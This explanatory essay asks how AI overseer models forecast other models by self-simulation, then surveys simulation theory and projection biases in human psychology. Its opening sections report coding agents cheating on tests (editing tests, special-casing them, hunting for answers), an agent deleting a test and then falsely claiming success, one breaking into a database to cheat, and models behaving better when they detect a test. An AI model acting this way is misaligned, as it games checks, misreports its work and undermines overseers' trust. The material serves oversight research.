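# When AI overseers predict other models by simulating themselves

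## What does it mean for an overseer to predict a model by simulating itself?

Companies and research groups use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to monitor other language models. The monitoring model, called the overseer, may review the other model's work, score its answers, or forecast what it will do in an untested situation. An overseer can forecast the behaviour of the other model, called the target, by working out what it would do itself in the same situation and expecting the target to do likewise. The first step is self-simulation, in which the overseer runs its own response process on the situation and observes the result. The second is projection, which means attributing one's own response, knowledge or values to another, whether or not this is justified. The forecast can be wrong because the overseer is mistaken about its own behaviour,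 or because the target behaves differently from the overseer.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can open files, write code and run commands, to make several failing tests in a project pass. Each test is a short program that runs the project's code and compares the result with an expected one. The agent can fix the code, or it can change the tests so that the faulty code passes. An overseer has to predict whether the agent will edit the tests.

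*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates a version of this situation in which honest success is impossible. It alters the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict their written descriptions. In one task, a test for a function that counts certain integers expected the answer 2, and the altered test expected 3. The agents had instructions to follow the description if it conflicted with the tests and to leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated. On a set of multi-file software tasks with contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time. These models are a convenient pair, although both date from 2025 and have successors.

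### Three routes to an answer

Suppose Opus 4.1 is the overseer and GPT-5 the target. If Opus 4.1 simulates itself correctly, it arrives at about an even chance of cheating, which is close to the truth for GPT-5 as well. But the overseer's question was about editing the tests, and there the two models part. Among the cheats that Zhong and colleagues sorted by method, the Claude models changed the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 used that method too, along with three others: objects that count as equal to anything, functions that change their answer depending on how often something has called them, and code that detects the particular test and returns what it expects. Each of the four made up more than 14% of its cheats. So an overseer with perfect knowledge of itself would do well on "will it cheat?" and badly on "will it edit the tests?", for the same target on the same tasks. (Nobody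 asked Opus 4.1 for such a forecast. The example only sets two measured patterns side by side.)

An overseer can also use theory-based prediction, relying on general knowledge of how AI agents behave instead of running its own response process. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that oversell their work and cheat, mostly on large or difficult tasks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, blocked access to the answers to a set of coding problems and found that nearly every model still searched for them in the project's history or elsewhere on the disk, mostly on the hardest problems. An overseer that knew of these findings would raise its estimate of the chance of cheating on a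 hard task and lower it for an easy one.

Choosing which general fact to apply is difficult. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied speed improvements that coding agents made to real software and found that the agents changed at least one test file in 37% of 1,259 fixes. Most of these changes were ordinary good practice. Over half of the test-changing fixes only added test cases, and just three removed any. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission and found severe cases in 1.9% of the sessions in a public collection. An overseer could therefore defend 50%, 37% or 2% as the general rate, depending on whether the tests are impossible to pass honestly and whether "edit the tests" covers harmless edits.

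The overseer can also consult the target's record, if it has one. The security company Gray Swan publishes such records in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Because the rates differ so much, knowing which model the target is helps the overseer more than most general facts about agents. Self-simulation can also be far off. If Fable 5.2 knew its own rate exactly and assumed Grok 4.7 shared it, it would predict a rate of about 4% instead of 50.9%.

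A model's record is a guide only to its behaviour in conditions like those that produced the record, and a newly released model has no record. On one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by rewording the instructions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, a couple of days' research, but if it holds up, a record from tests may make a model look better than it is in use.

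An overseer can mix the three routes, and its answer alone will not show which it used. It could answer "probably yes" by simulating itself, by drawing on what it has read about AI agents, or by consulting a table of past results. If it adds "because that is what I would do", that is only weak evidence of self-simulation, since a model can write that sentence without having simulated anything. Showing that an overseer forecasts well therefore does not show that it does so by self-simulation.

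### Prompts, sampling and written reasoning

A language model extends a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token, which is called sampling. The probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. A higher temperature makes the draw more random. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 70% and 30% at temperature 1, they become about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the likelier token.

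A coding agent samples thousands of tokens in a session. Two runs from the same prompt can diverge at an early token and end with different files, with the tests intact in only one of them. An overseer can predict what the target will do at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it should give a probability.

Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. This adjusts the model's internal numbers, which changes its behaviour, sometimes well beyond what the examples cover. Fine-tuning can therefore make a target's record out of date. Researchers also use it to teach models to forecast.

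Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see it as an opportunity for oversight because a monitor can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave, though they warn that this method misses some cases and may not last. An overseer making a forecast can also use chain of thought to simulate itself, by writing out what it would do and then reading its own text.

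Self-simulation in the narrower sense happens without any such text. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which reports the best-known experiments on whether models can predict themselves, describes how it might work. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether its answer to some prompt would be an even or an odd number. The model might internally compute the answer and work out whether it is even, then output only "even" or "odd". The question has to be about a property of the answer because, if the researcher asked for the answer itself, the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply respond to the prompt. The paper presents this mechanism as a natural hypothesis; its experiments chiefly tested whether models have such self-knowledge at all.

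The hypothesis is more plausible when the overseer is predicting a single number than when it is predicting a coding session. A session can involve hundreds of commands, each depending on the output of the last, and it is hard to see how a model could simulate them all in the computation that produces a single "yes". It might simulate its first inclination on seeing the failing tests, but that may not determine how the session ends.

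### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, researchers run the target on the actual prompt in a separate session and compare its response with the forecast. The target's response to the prompt is its object-level behaviour, as opposed to any output describing what it would do. Binder and colleagues do this for single answers at temperature 0 and for the spread of answers at temperature 1.

The share of correct forecasts means little without a baseline. If a model gives even numbers 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says "even" scores 80% without understanding anything about the individual prompts. The accuracy from always giving the most common answer is called the base-rate baseline, and Binder and colleagues count self-prediction as a failure if it does no better.

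The baseline is hard to beat when misbehaviour is rare. Given Gray Swan's 0.8% cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, an overseer that always answers "it will not cheat" would be right in 99.2% of those runs and would never raise an alarm. Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helps somewhat. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. A forecaster who always states the true base rate *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and about 0.008 for Astra's cheating. To beat that score, the overseer must identify the situations in which the target is more likely to cheat.

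The baseline also uses information that an overseer may lack, because learning the target's most common answer requires observing the target many times. When the target is new, an overseer can do worse than the baseline and still be the best available source of predictions.

### Forecasting, recognising and grading

Overseers sometimes forecast a model's behaviour, but in current practice they more often read a transcript, the log of what an agent has already done, and decide whether it contains misbehaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), for example, the model GLM-5 judged whether each of 166 edits by coding agents was meant to pass the tests without properly solving the task. Zhang's judge read whole sessions, including one in which an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

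In these cases the overseer can see the behaviour without having to predict it, but often has to infer its purpose. A branch that handles one input separately may be a legitimate special case or a way to fool one test, and an overseer might decide by asking what would have led it to write the same lines. It would then be using self-simulation to infer motives, with the risk that conduct it shares looks normal to it. Developers can leave less room for this by setting explicit rules, as Zhang did with a written decision procedure and worked examples. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found a model judge highly effective at spotting unambiguous test-gaming. Judges do worse when the code is complicated. The monitors of Zhong and colleagues caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on short programming puzzles and 42–65% on the multi-file tasks. These detection rates do not show whether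 the judges simulated anything.

The remaining job is grading, where the overseer scores an output's quality or picks the better of two. The overseer might work out its own solution first and reward outputs that resemble it, so it would treat a mistake it shares with the target as correct. Graders can also show self-preference, meaning they tend to rate their own outputs higher than the quality warrants. This could happen without simulation, for instance if the grader favors familiar phrasing.

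### Why forecast a model that one could run?

Running the target on the prompt gives the answer directly, and there is little reason to do anything else when that is cheap and safe. It first becomes impractical when the behaviour is rare. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in a thousand runs, and each run may be an expensive agent session that lasts for hours.

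Some runs are also dangerous in themselves. Zhang mentions an internal OpenAI agent that broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Even a rough forecast is useful before a test that could cause the harm it is meant to detect.

An overseer may also have to predict a target that has already run, or is still running, without being able to see how it reached its decision. AISI's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that models need less and less written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. An overseer that sees only the target's actions must infer the reasoning behind them before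 it can forecast the next step, and its own reasoning is the most readily available example.

### Other things called simulation

Some writers call language models "simulators" in a different sense. Training teaches a model to continue text by all kinds of people, so it can write in the voice of a physicist, a villain or a helpful assistant. On this view, the assistant that users talk to is one of many characters the model can produce. Critics of the word object that a model can predict text without stepping any process through time. In this sense of the word, a model simulates a character, whereas in self-simulation an overseer simulates its own response to the situation. An overseer can do the first without the second. If it writes a scene with GPT-5 as the main character and draws only on what it has learned about GPT-5, its forecast is theory-based.

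This kind of prediction is related to simulation theory in the philosophy of mind, the view that people predict one another by using their own minds as a model. It is unrelated to the simulation hypothesis, the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

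## How do simulation and theory differ as ways of predicting another mind?

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed the modern form of simulation theory in 1986. Most philosophers and psychologists at the time thought that people predict one another from general knowledge about minds. The two sides never settled the dispute, but they worked out what evidence would support each method.

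### Two ways to predict a person

Philosophers call the older view theory-theory because, on this view, ordinary people have a theory of the mind, meaning a set of principles that link what people perceive, believe and want to what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example that someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action. Anyone who knows that Steve wants a banana, and that he believes the local shop has some, can use this principle to predict that he will go there.

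Most people couldn't state such principles. Theory-theorists reply that most people can't state the grammar of their language either, yet they notice at once when a sentence is wrong. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, draws this comparison and describes the knowledge as tacit, meaning that it guides people's judgements without their awareness. Theory-theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Some think children build it by testing hypotheses, much as scientists do, and others think much of it is innate.

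*Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992) explains the contrast with an example from engineering. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate it from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. If the model resembles the plane in the respects that matter, the test gives the right answer even if the engineer can't explain why. Simulation theorists think that predicting a person is like using the wind tunnel, except that nobody has to build the model because everyone already has a human mind.

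Gordon's example, which Davies quotes, starts with self-prediction. A man wonders what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. He imagines hearing them and, drawing on his real beliefs, such as that nobody ought to be down there, makes a pretend decision about what to do. To predict someone else, he does the same after adjusting for relevant differences between them. Heal, in *Replication and Functionalism* (1986), called this the replicative strategy and argued that it was the much more plausible account of what people do. Part of its appeal, as Gordon (2025) explains in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, is that a brain that can use itself as a stand-in has little need to store a general theory of systems like itself.

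### Goldman's procedure

Alvin Goldman took up the idea in 1989 and gave it its fullest treatment in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*. He breaks simulation into steps. Suppose Ana wants to predict whether her colleague Ben will accept a job in another country.

Ana begins by creating pretend inputs. She imagines having the offer, along with the beliefs and desires she thinks Ben has. She thinks he wants to live near his parents and believes the new job would allow it. She has to get these beliefs and desires from somewhere, and Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, complain that simulation theorists say little about how people do this.

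She then feeds the inputs into her own decision-making system and runs it offline, meaning that the system works as usual but its output does not control her behaviour. She therefore reaches a pretend decision to accept the job and does not hand in her notice. In Goldman's account, she looks inward and recognises the result as a decision to take the job. Finally, she attributes that decision to Ben.

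Throughout, Ana has to keep her own beliefs and desires out of the process, which Goldman calls quarantine. If she hates hot weather and the job is in Singapore, her dislike may lead her to predict, wrongly, that Ben will refuse. This separation takes effort, so Goldman expects people to make egocentric errors, attributing to others what they would think or want themselves. A well-known example is the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to assume that others know what they know themselves.

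Goldman's 1989 paper gives two conditions for successful simulation. Ana's pretend starting states must match Ben's real ones, and the same kind of process must lead each of them from those states to the decision. Ana can be right without knowing how the process works or anything else about psychology.

Using oneself as a model does not always require pretending. To predict what a colleague will get for 123 + 456 + 789, someone can do the sum and predict that the colleague will also get 1,368. Stich and Nichols call this actual-situation simulation. They are sure that people use it, but they doubt that people can run a decision system on beliefs and desires they do not have.

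### Could simulation be theory in disguise?

Ana's imagining might itself draw on a theory. Daniel Dennett raised this objection in 1987. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind can only go by what she knows about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that people, unlike bridges, resemble the person simulating them, so she can run the other person's process in herself without having to describe it. Jackson (1999) objected that she must then assume that people are alike, which is already a piece of theory. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that simulation may work because people are alike, whether or not the simulator believes they are.

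This exchange affects how to define simulation. Susan Hurley noticed that a definition based on resemblance alone is too broad. Someone with an enormous store of information about human decisions could reason their way to a state closely resembling Ben's, and nobody would want to call that simulation. The Encyclopedia's definition therefore requires the imagined decision both to resemble the real one and to come from reusing the kind of mechanism that makes real decisions. The second requirement rules out the person who reasons from stored information.

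Davies also notes that a decision-making mechanism might have the same structure as a psychological theory, with one component for each principle. On some accounts, having such a mechanism is enough to know the theory tacitly, so simulation would also use a theory. He separates the two by what the predictor reasons about. A theorist reasons from premises about Ben's mind, such as "Ben believes that the job is near his parents", while a simulator imagines having that belief and reasons only about the job and the parents. Stich and Nichols had instead counted a prediction as theory-based only if the theory lies outside the system that makes the predictor's own decisions. Heal, in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, warned that the whole dispute could turn out to be illusory if such definitions are not drawn carefully.

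### Where Gordon and Heal part from Goldman

Gordon rejects the step in which Ana looks inward. He thinks she imagines being Ben, so that "I" temporarily refers to him and the decision she reaches already represents his. She therefore doesn't have to observe a decision in herself and infer a similar one in Ben. To find out whether Ben believes that the job is permanent, she asks herself, while imagining being Ben, whether the job is permanent. Perner (1994) agrees that imagining being someone takes no introspection, but thinks that some form of introspection is necessary afterwards, when the predictor has to answer a question about the other person's state of mind.

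In his 2025 paper, Gordon proposes that people start from a shared world, meaning the facts as they take them to be, without marking them as "known to me" or "known to her". They make corrections only where these facts fail to account for what someone does. If a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into a deep puddle, an observer explains this by excluding the puddle from the facts that guide the man's planning. Treating someone as ignorant therefore takes a step that treating them as knowing does not. Gordon compares this with video compression, which stores only what changes from one frame to the next. On this account, an egocentric error is a failure to make a correction, whereas for Goldman it is a failure to quarantine the predictor's own mental states.

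Heal disagrees about how widely simulation applies. She restricts it to thoughts with rational links between them, where the content of the first makes the second intelligible. Ben's wish to live near his parents and his belief about the job give him a reason to accept it, so Ana can simulate the decision. If Ben takes a drug, Ana cannot work out its effect on his mood by imagining that she has taken it, and needs information about what the drug does.

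Heal also thinks that part of the view is true a priori, meaning that reflection can establish it without experiments. According to *Rethinking Co-cognition*, she calls this part, which concerns people's ordinary abilities, "co-cognition" and keeps "off-line simulation" for the empirical hypothesis about the underlying mechanisms. Experiments like those described below bear directly on Goldman's theory but might not affect Heal's a priori claim.

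### The lottery ticket

In 1992, Stich and Nichols pointed out a testable difference between simulation and theory. Ana's decision-making system has whatever quirks human decision-making has, so if she predicts Ben by simulation, her pretend decisions should reflect those quirks even if she has never heard of them. If she predicts him from a theory, her prediction will miss any quirk the theory leaves out. Stich and Nichols call a process cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs about psychology, or gaps in them, can affect its result. They argued that simulation is not penetrable, so evidence that ignorance of psychology causes wrong predictions would count against it.

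Stich and Nichols argue against simulation using a lottery experiment that Ellen Langer published in 1975. People who had agreed to buy a ticket either chose one or were handed one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for significantly more, although choosing a ticket does not improve its chances of winning. In a later study, subjects watched one of two versions of a videotape of a man in this situation, which differed only in whether he had chosen his ticket, and predicted how much he would ask for it. Subjects who saw him choose did not predict a higher price. Stich and Nichols argue that if subjects had been simulating him, their predictions should have reflected the effect even if they didn't know about it. A theory that does not include the effect would produce this mistake.

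Kühberger and colleagues (1995) question whether Langer's result replicates, and if the effect is not real, the people watching the tape made no mistake. Loewenstein and Adler (1995) provide more secure evidence for the argument. They let people examine a mug and asked them the lowest price they would accept for it if they owned it. Soon afterwards, the experimenters gave them a mug like it and offered to buy it back. People systematically asked for more than they had predicted. They were predicting their own behaviour a short time ahead, so a difference between two minds cannot explain the error.

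Heal accepts that ignorance should not harm a properly set up simulation, but she argues that false beliefs can. Ana might simulate Ben correctly and then discard the result because a friend of his has told her that he will refuse. She might also start from a wrong input, or be so angry about something else that her decision system runs differently from his. Stich and Nichols concede these points and withdraw their claim that simulation is impenetrable. But nobody has identified a false belief or a mood that would explain the ticket or mug results, and Heal thinks such an explanation is unlikely.

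Heal relies instead on her restriction to rational links. Choosing a ticket gives nobody a reason to value it more, so the effect is not rational and lies outside what simulation can predict. Stich and Nichols answer that people predict plenty of irrational reactions. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, two travellers get stuck in the same traffic jam and miss their flights, one by thirty minutes and the other by five. 96% of subjects said the man who missed his flight by five minutes would be more upset. They are probably right, though Stich and Nichols know of no test, and it is hard to see what better reason he has to be upset. Heal allows "rational" to cover shortcuts and habits, but gives no rule for deciding which ones. Without one, "rational" amounts to "whatever people predict correctly", and the restriction explains nothing.

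Stich and Nichols keep another part of her idea, that pretend states may not trigger some of the mechanisms that real ones do. For example, imagining that one owns a mug may not produce the attachment that comes with owning it. Only experiments can show which mechanisms respond to pretence. This version, which they call restricted simulation, fits the mug results as well as the view that people predict from an incomplete theory. So a failure to foresee an effect is not, by itself, evidence for either side.

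### The argument from error

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, looks at the direction of people's mistakes. She begins with a rubber ring that leaves the end of a spiral water slide. Many people expect it to go on curving through the air, and almost nobody expects it to curve the opposite way. Errors that all lean to one side suggest a false theory of motion. Someone who tested the question with a scale model would also make mistakes, but they would scatter around the right answer. (This assumes a faithful model. A distorted one would also err to one side, in the direction of its own distortion.)

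Predictions about minds can also err consistently in one direction. In an experiment by Ruffman (1996), a four-year-old and another observer saw a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both watched someone move a hidden bead from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the observer thought it was, most children said red, and none said yellow. Children who projected their own knowledge would have said green, and children who simulated the observer accurately would have said that he did not know. Saxe thinks that the children apply a false rule that people who do not know something get it wrong.

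Saxe's other case comes from Kruger and Gilovich (1999), who asked husbands and wives separately how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriage. Each then predicted the other's answers. Spouses claimed responsibility for good and bad events about equally, but each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who did not know the couples expected an even stronger bias. Saxe grants that wrong inputs can explain the curse of knowledge, but thinks a simulation theorist must also explain why the inputs are wrong in these particular ways.

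*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016) replies that the predictor's biases may not match those of the person predicted. Its clearest example is Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which 26 of 40 participants obeyed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest available. Fourteen Yale students who read a description of the experiment predicted that between 0% and 3% would go that far. The students were calm and nobody was giving them orders, so their simulations left out the pressure to conform that the participants felt.

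This is a reasonable account of errors in which the predictor leaves something out, and it resembles restricted simulation, with emotion as the omitted factor. There is little direct evidence for it. Short and Riggs cite an experiment in which participants still believed they were good or bad at a task after learning that their scores were fake. People who had watched through a one-way mirror also kept the same beliefs about the participants. The experiment shows that observers can acquire the bias, but the reply depends on the further claim that acquiring it improves their predictions, which the experiment does not show.

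Short and Riggs's reply fails for the married couples. They suggest that people claim too much responsibility for everything, good and bad, because they remember their own actions more easily than their partner's, and that the predictors left this bias out. But a wife who left it out would expect her husband to claim his fair share of both good and bad, and would have no reason to expect him to dodge blame. The predictors instead added a bias that their spouses did not show. They were not emotionally distant from their spouses' situation either, since they had just answered the same questions about the same marriage. A belief that people are self-serving easily explains the error, and 83% of the students voiced such a belief about at least one of the activities. Short and Riggs object that a prediction can fit a rule without having come from one. That is true, but they still need to explain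 where the added bias came from.

Short and Riggs treat the beads separately. To simulate the observer, the child has to ignore the fact that the bead is green. If "green" is still suppressed when she answers, "red" is the only colour left. This explains the error without a false rule. Short and Riggs think children outgrow the error by gaining better control over what they suppress, whereas Saxe thinks they give up the rule. So the bead results don't settle whether children simulate or use a theory, but the couples results are still evidence that people use a theory.

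### Mixed accounts and self-knowledge

Many researchers now think that people use both methods, though they disagree about how the two combine. Saxe suggests that the predictor uses a theory of mind to set up the simulation, by working out how the other person's beliefs differ from her own, and to constrain how it runs. Stich and Nichols describe another possibility, in which Ana simulates Ben's reasoning to find out what he will come to believe, then uses a theory to predict what he will do about it. People could also use simulation to check rules. Someone may know the rule that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, but realize by imagining his situation that he would not be happy to find one today.

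Nichols and Stich later proposed, as a rough rule, to presume that people's accurate predictions come from simulation and their inaccurate ones from something else. Saxe disagrees, because a theory full of simplifications can still be right most of the time. Her point is a good one, since accuracy depends on how well the method suits the case, and either simulation or theory can suit it.

Peter Carruthers questions Goldman's assumption that people can know their own decisions and beliefs directly. He argues that people work out their own attitudes by interpreting what they do, say and picture to themselves, using the same faculty they use on others. If Goldman were right, one would expect to find creatures, or people with some impairment, that can recognise their own mental states but not those of others, and Carruthers finds none. The psychologist Daryl Bem had reached a similar view in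 the 1960s. He observed that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions, and concluded that both were applying the same theory.

Gordon's version partly escapes the objection because it doesn't require introspection. Ana can find out what she believes about the job by thinking about the job. But Carruthers points out that this method works for beliefs at best, and it is hard to see how she could use it to learn what she intends or fears.

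His argument does not undermine the middle step of Goldman's procedure. Ana could run her decision system offline correctly and then misread the result, so poor self-knowledge does not rule out simulation. Similarly, if a person makes the same mistake about herself and about someone else, that does not show that she simulates, because she may be applying one false theory to both.

### Telling the two apart

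Simulation and theory should lead to different observable errors. If Ana predicts Ben's decisions by simulating him, her predictions should reflect her own decision-making habits, including ones that she doesn't know she has and that Ben lacks. If she relies on a theory, her mistakes should resemble those of other people who hold the same theory, even if they behave differently from her. A test to distinguish the two must compare her predictions with what she actually does when she faces the decision, because what she says she would do may also come from the theory.

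A study by Wimmer and colleagues, which Stich and Nichols describe, supports theory because four-year-olds' predictions about another person did not follow their own response. Each child and another person saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. Someone then moved one item into a bag out of the other person's sight, but told that person about the move. Children who had to infer the bag's contents from the same information did so easily, yet most denied that the other person could know what was in it.

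A predictor's errors about facts tell us less about whether she is simulating than her errors in reasoning do. Suppose that Nichols has to predict who Stich would expect to become president if the sitting president died. Even if Nichols uses a theory of how people draw inferences, he needs to know who Stich thinks is vice president, and he will probably assume that Stich shares his own belief. If that belief is wrong, his prediction will repeat the error even though he hasn't simulated Stich. A better test is whether a quirk in how the predictor makes decisions also appears in her predictions, especially if she doesn't know she has it.

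Brain damage could help test whether people predict others by simulation or by theory. Stich and Nichols reason that if people predict decisions by simulation, damage to someone's own decision-making should impair their predictions in the same way. If they use a separate theory, a person might decide bizarrely and still predict others well. The nearest evidence described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is about emotion rather than decisions. People with Huntington's disease, who have difficulty feeling disgust, also have difficulty recognising it in faces, even though their knowledge about disgust is intact. They can still recognise it from other visual cues. Barlassina (2013) concludes that people use simulation to recognise disgust in faces but need theory as well.

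The other difference is whether correcting the predictor's theory changes the prediction. An experimenter could tell the people watching Langer's videotape that buyers who choose their own tickets ask for more. This adds a principle to their theory without changing how they make decisions themselves, so their predictions should rise if they use theory but not if they only simulate. A rise would not prove that they had used theory from the start, because a person can simulate and then overrule the result, as Heal pointed out. If people understand and believe the correction but their predictions stay the same, that is stronger evidence of simulation, since a theory that included the effect would have given a different answer.

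## When is one's own behaviour good evidence about someone else's?

A person who expects others to act as she would may be simulating them, or she may be applying a theory that everyone is like her. Either way, her accuracy depends on how similar the others are to her and how much weight she gives her own case. Psychologists have studied this projection since at least 1931, when Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in exams also expected more cheating from other students.

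### False consensus

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this pattern and tested it in four studies at Stanford University. In the first, 320 students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, who then reveals that a crew has filmed the conversation and asks to use it in an advertisement. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would agree, and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would agree estimated on average that 75.6% of their peers would agree, while those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. Across the four stories, the average gap between the two groups was 17 percentage points.

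The last study gave participants a real choice. An experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who agreed estimated that 62.2% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0%.

In *False Consensus Effect*, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári describe the effect as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviour. Ross and colleagues define it as a difference between groups: people who make a choice think it more common than people who do not. By their definition, a tightrope walker who knows that hardly anyone would join him can still show the effect. The sandwich-board results fit Ross and colleagues' definition better. Overall, 60% of the students agreed, so the agreers were almost right and the refusers were far off. With the "Eat at Joe's" sign, 70%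 agreed and the agreers guessed 60.8%, so they underestimated how many people were like them.

Some of the gap may arise because people imagine different situations. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger false consensus effects on questions that leave more room for interpretation. Two students who read the same words are predicting responses to different situations if one imagines a pleasant stroll and the other an hour of ridicule.

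Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge the character of one person who had agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. Students who had refused themselves drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed, as if refusing were normal and agreeing needed a special explanation. Those who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both people. A predictor who projects may therefore also misjudge what someone's behaviour reveals about their character.

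### The curse of knowledge

People also project their own knowledge onto others. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) gave 51 business students early-1980 reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. A second group saw the same reports plus the actual earnings, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The actual earnings were useless for this task because the first group had never seen them.

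The second group's guesses nevertheless leaned towards it. Camerer and colleagues describe the lean with a number *w*:

guess = *w* × (actual earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (first group's average prediction)

A *w* of 0 means the guesser ignored the extra knowledge, and a *w* of 1 means she assumed that everyone shares it. The guesses fell in between. One of the reports suggests how this could happen. Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would have less effect in 1980. To a reader who knows the answer, that remark looks like the most important one in the report, and she may assume that other readers noticed it too.

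Telling guessers the right answer after each company did not reduce the bias, but trading did. When other students bought and sold assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, the traders' guesses showed about half as much bias. Camerer and colleagues conclude that incentives do not reduce the bias, but everyone in their experiment earned money for accurate guesses, so it can show only that the bias persists when people are paid, not whether payment reduces it.

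An overseer can be in the second group's position when it knows something the target does not. For example, if it knows a task is a trap, it may expect the target to notice clues that are obvious only in hindsight.

### Projection bias

The third kind of projection is from one's present state to a different one. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people correctly foresee which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Their evidence includes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose when hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

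| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Workers who expected to be hungry chose more unhealthy snacks, so they understood that hunger would affect what they wanted. But their current hunger also affected the choice, even though it would have passed by the time the snack arrived.

Loewenstein and colleagues model this with a formula like Camerer's. If *u*(*c*, *s*) is the satisfaction a person gets from consuming *c* in state *s*, then someone now in state *s*′ predicts

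(1 − *α*) *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s*′)

where *α* runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (complete projection of present tastes). As a rough illustration, the formula can be applied to the percentages in the table. If 78% and 26% are the true preferences of hungry and full people, the full workers' 56% gives an *α* of about 0.42, and the hungry workers' 42% gives about 0.31.

The same thing happens when people predict someone else. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups earned money for accurate guesses and knew which way the other group differed, but their guesses moved only a little over half the way from their own price to the other group's.

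Van Boven and his coauthors split predicting another person's reaction to an emotional situation into two judgements. The predictor first estimates how she would react herself, then adjusts for differences between herself and the other person. The mug owners could have misjudged how they would feel without a mug, or how buyers differ from them, and we can't tell which from their guesses alone.

### Adjusting too little

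In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose that people estimate someone else's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in small steps, checking after each step whether the result is plausible for the other person. On this account, people adjust too little because they stop at the first plausible answer, which is at the end of the plausible range closest to their own view.

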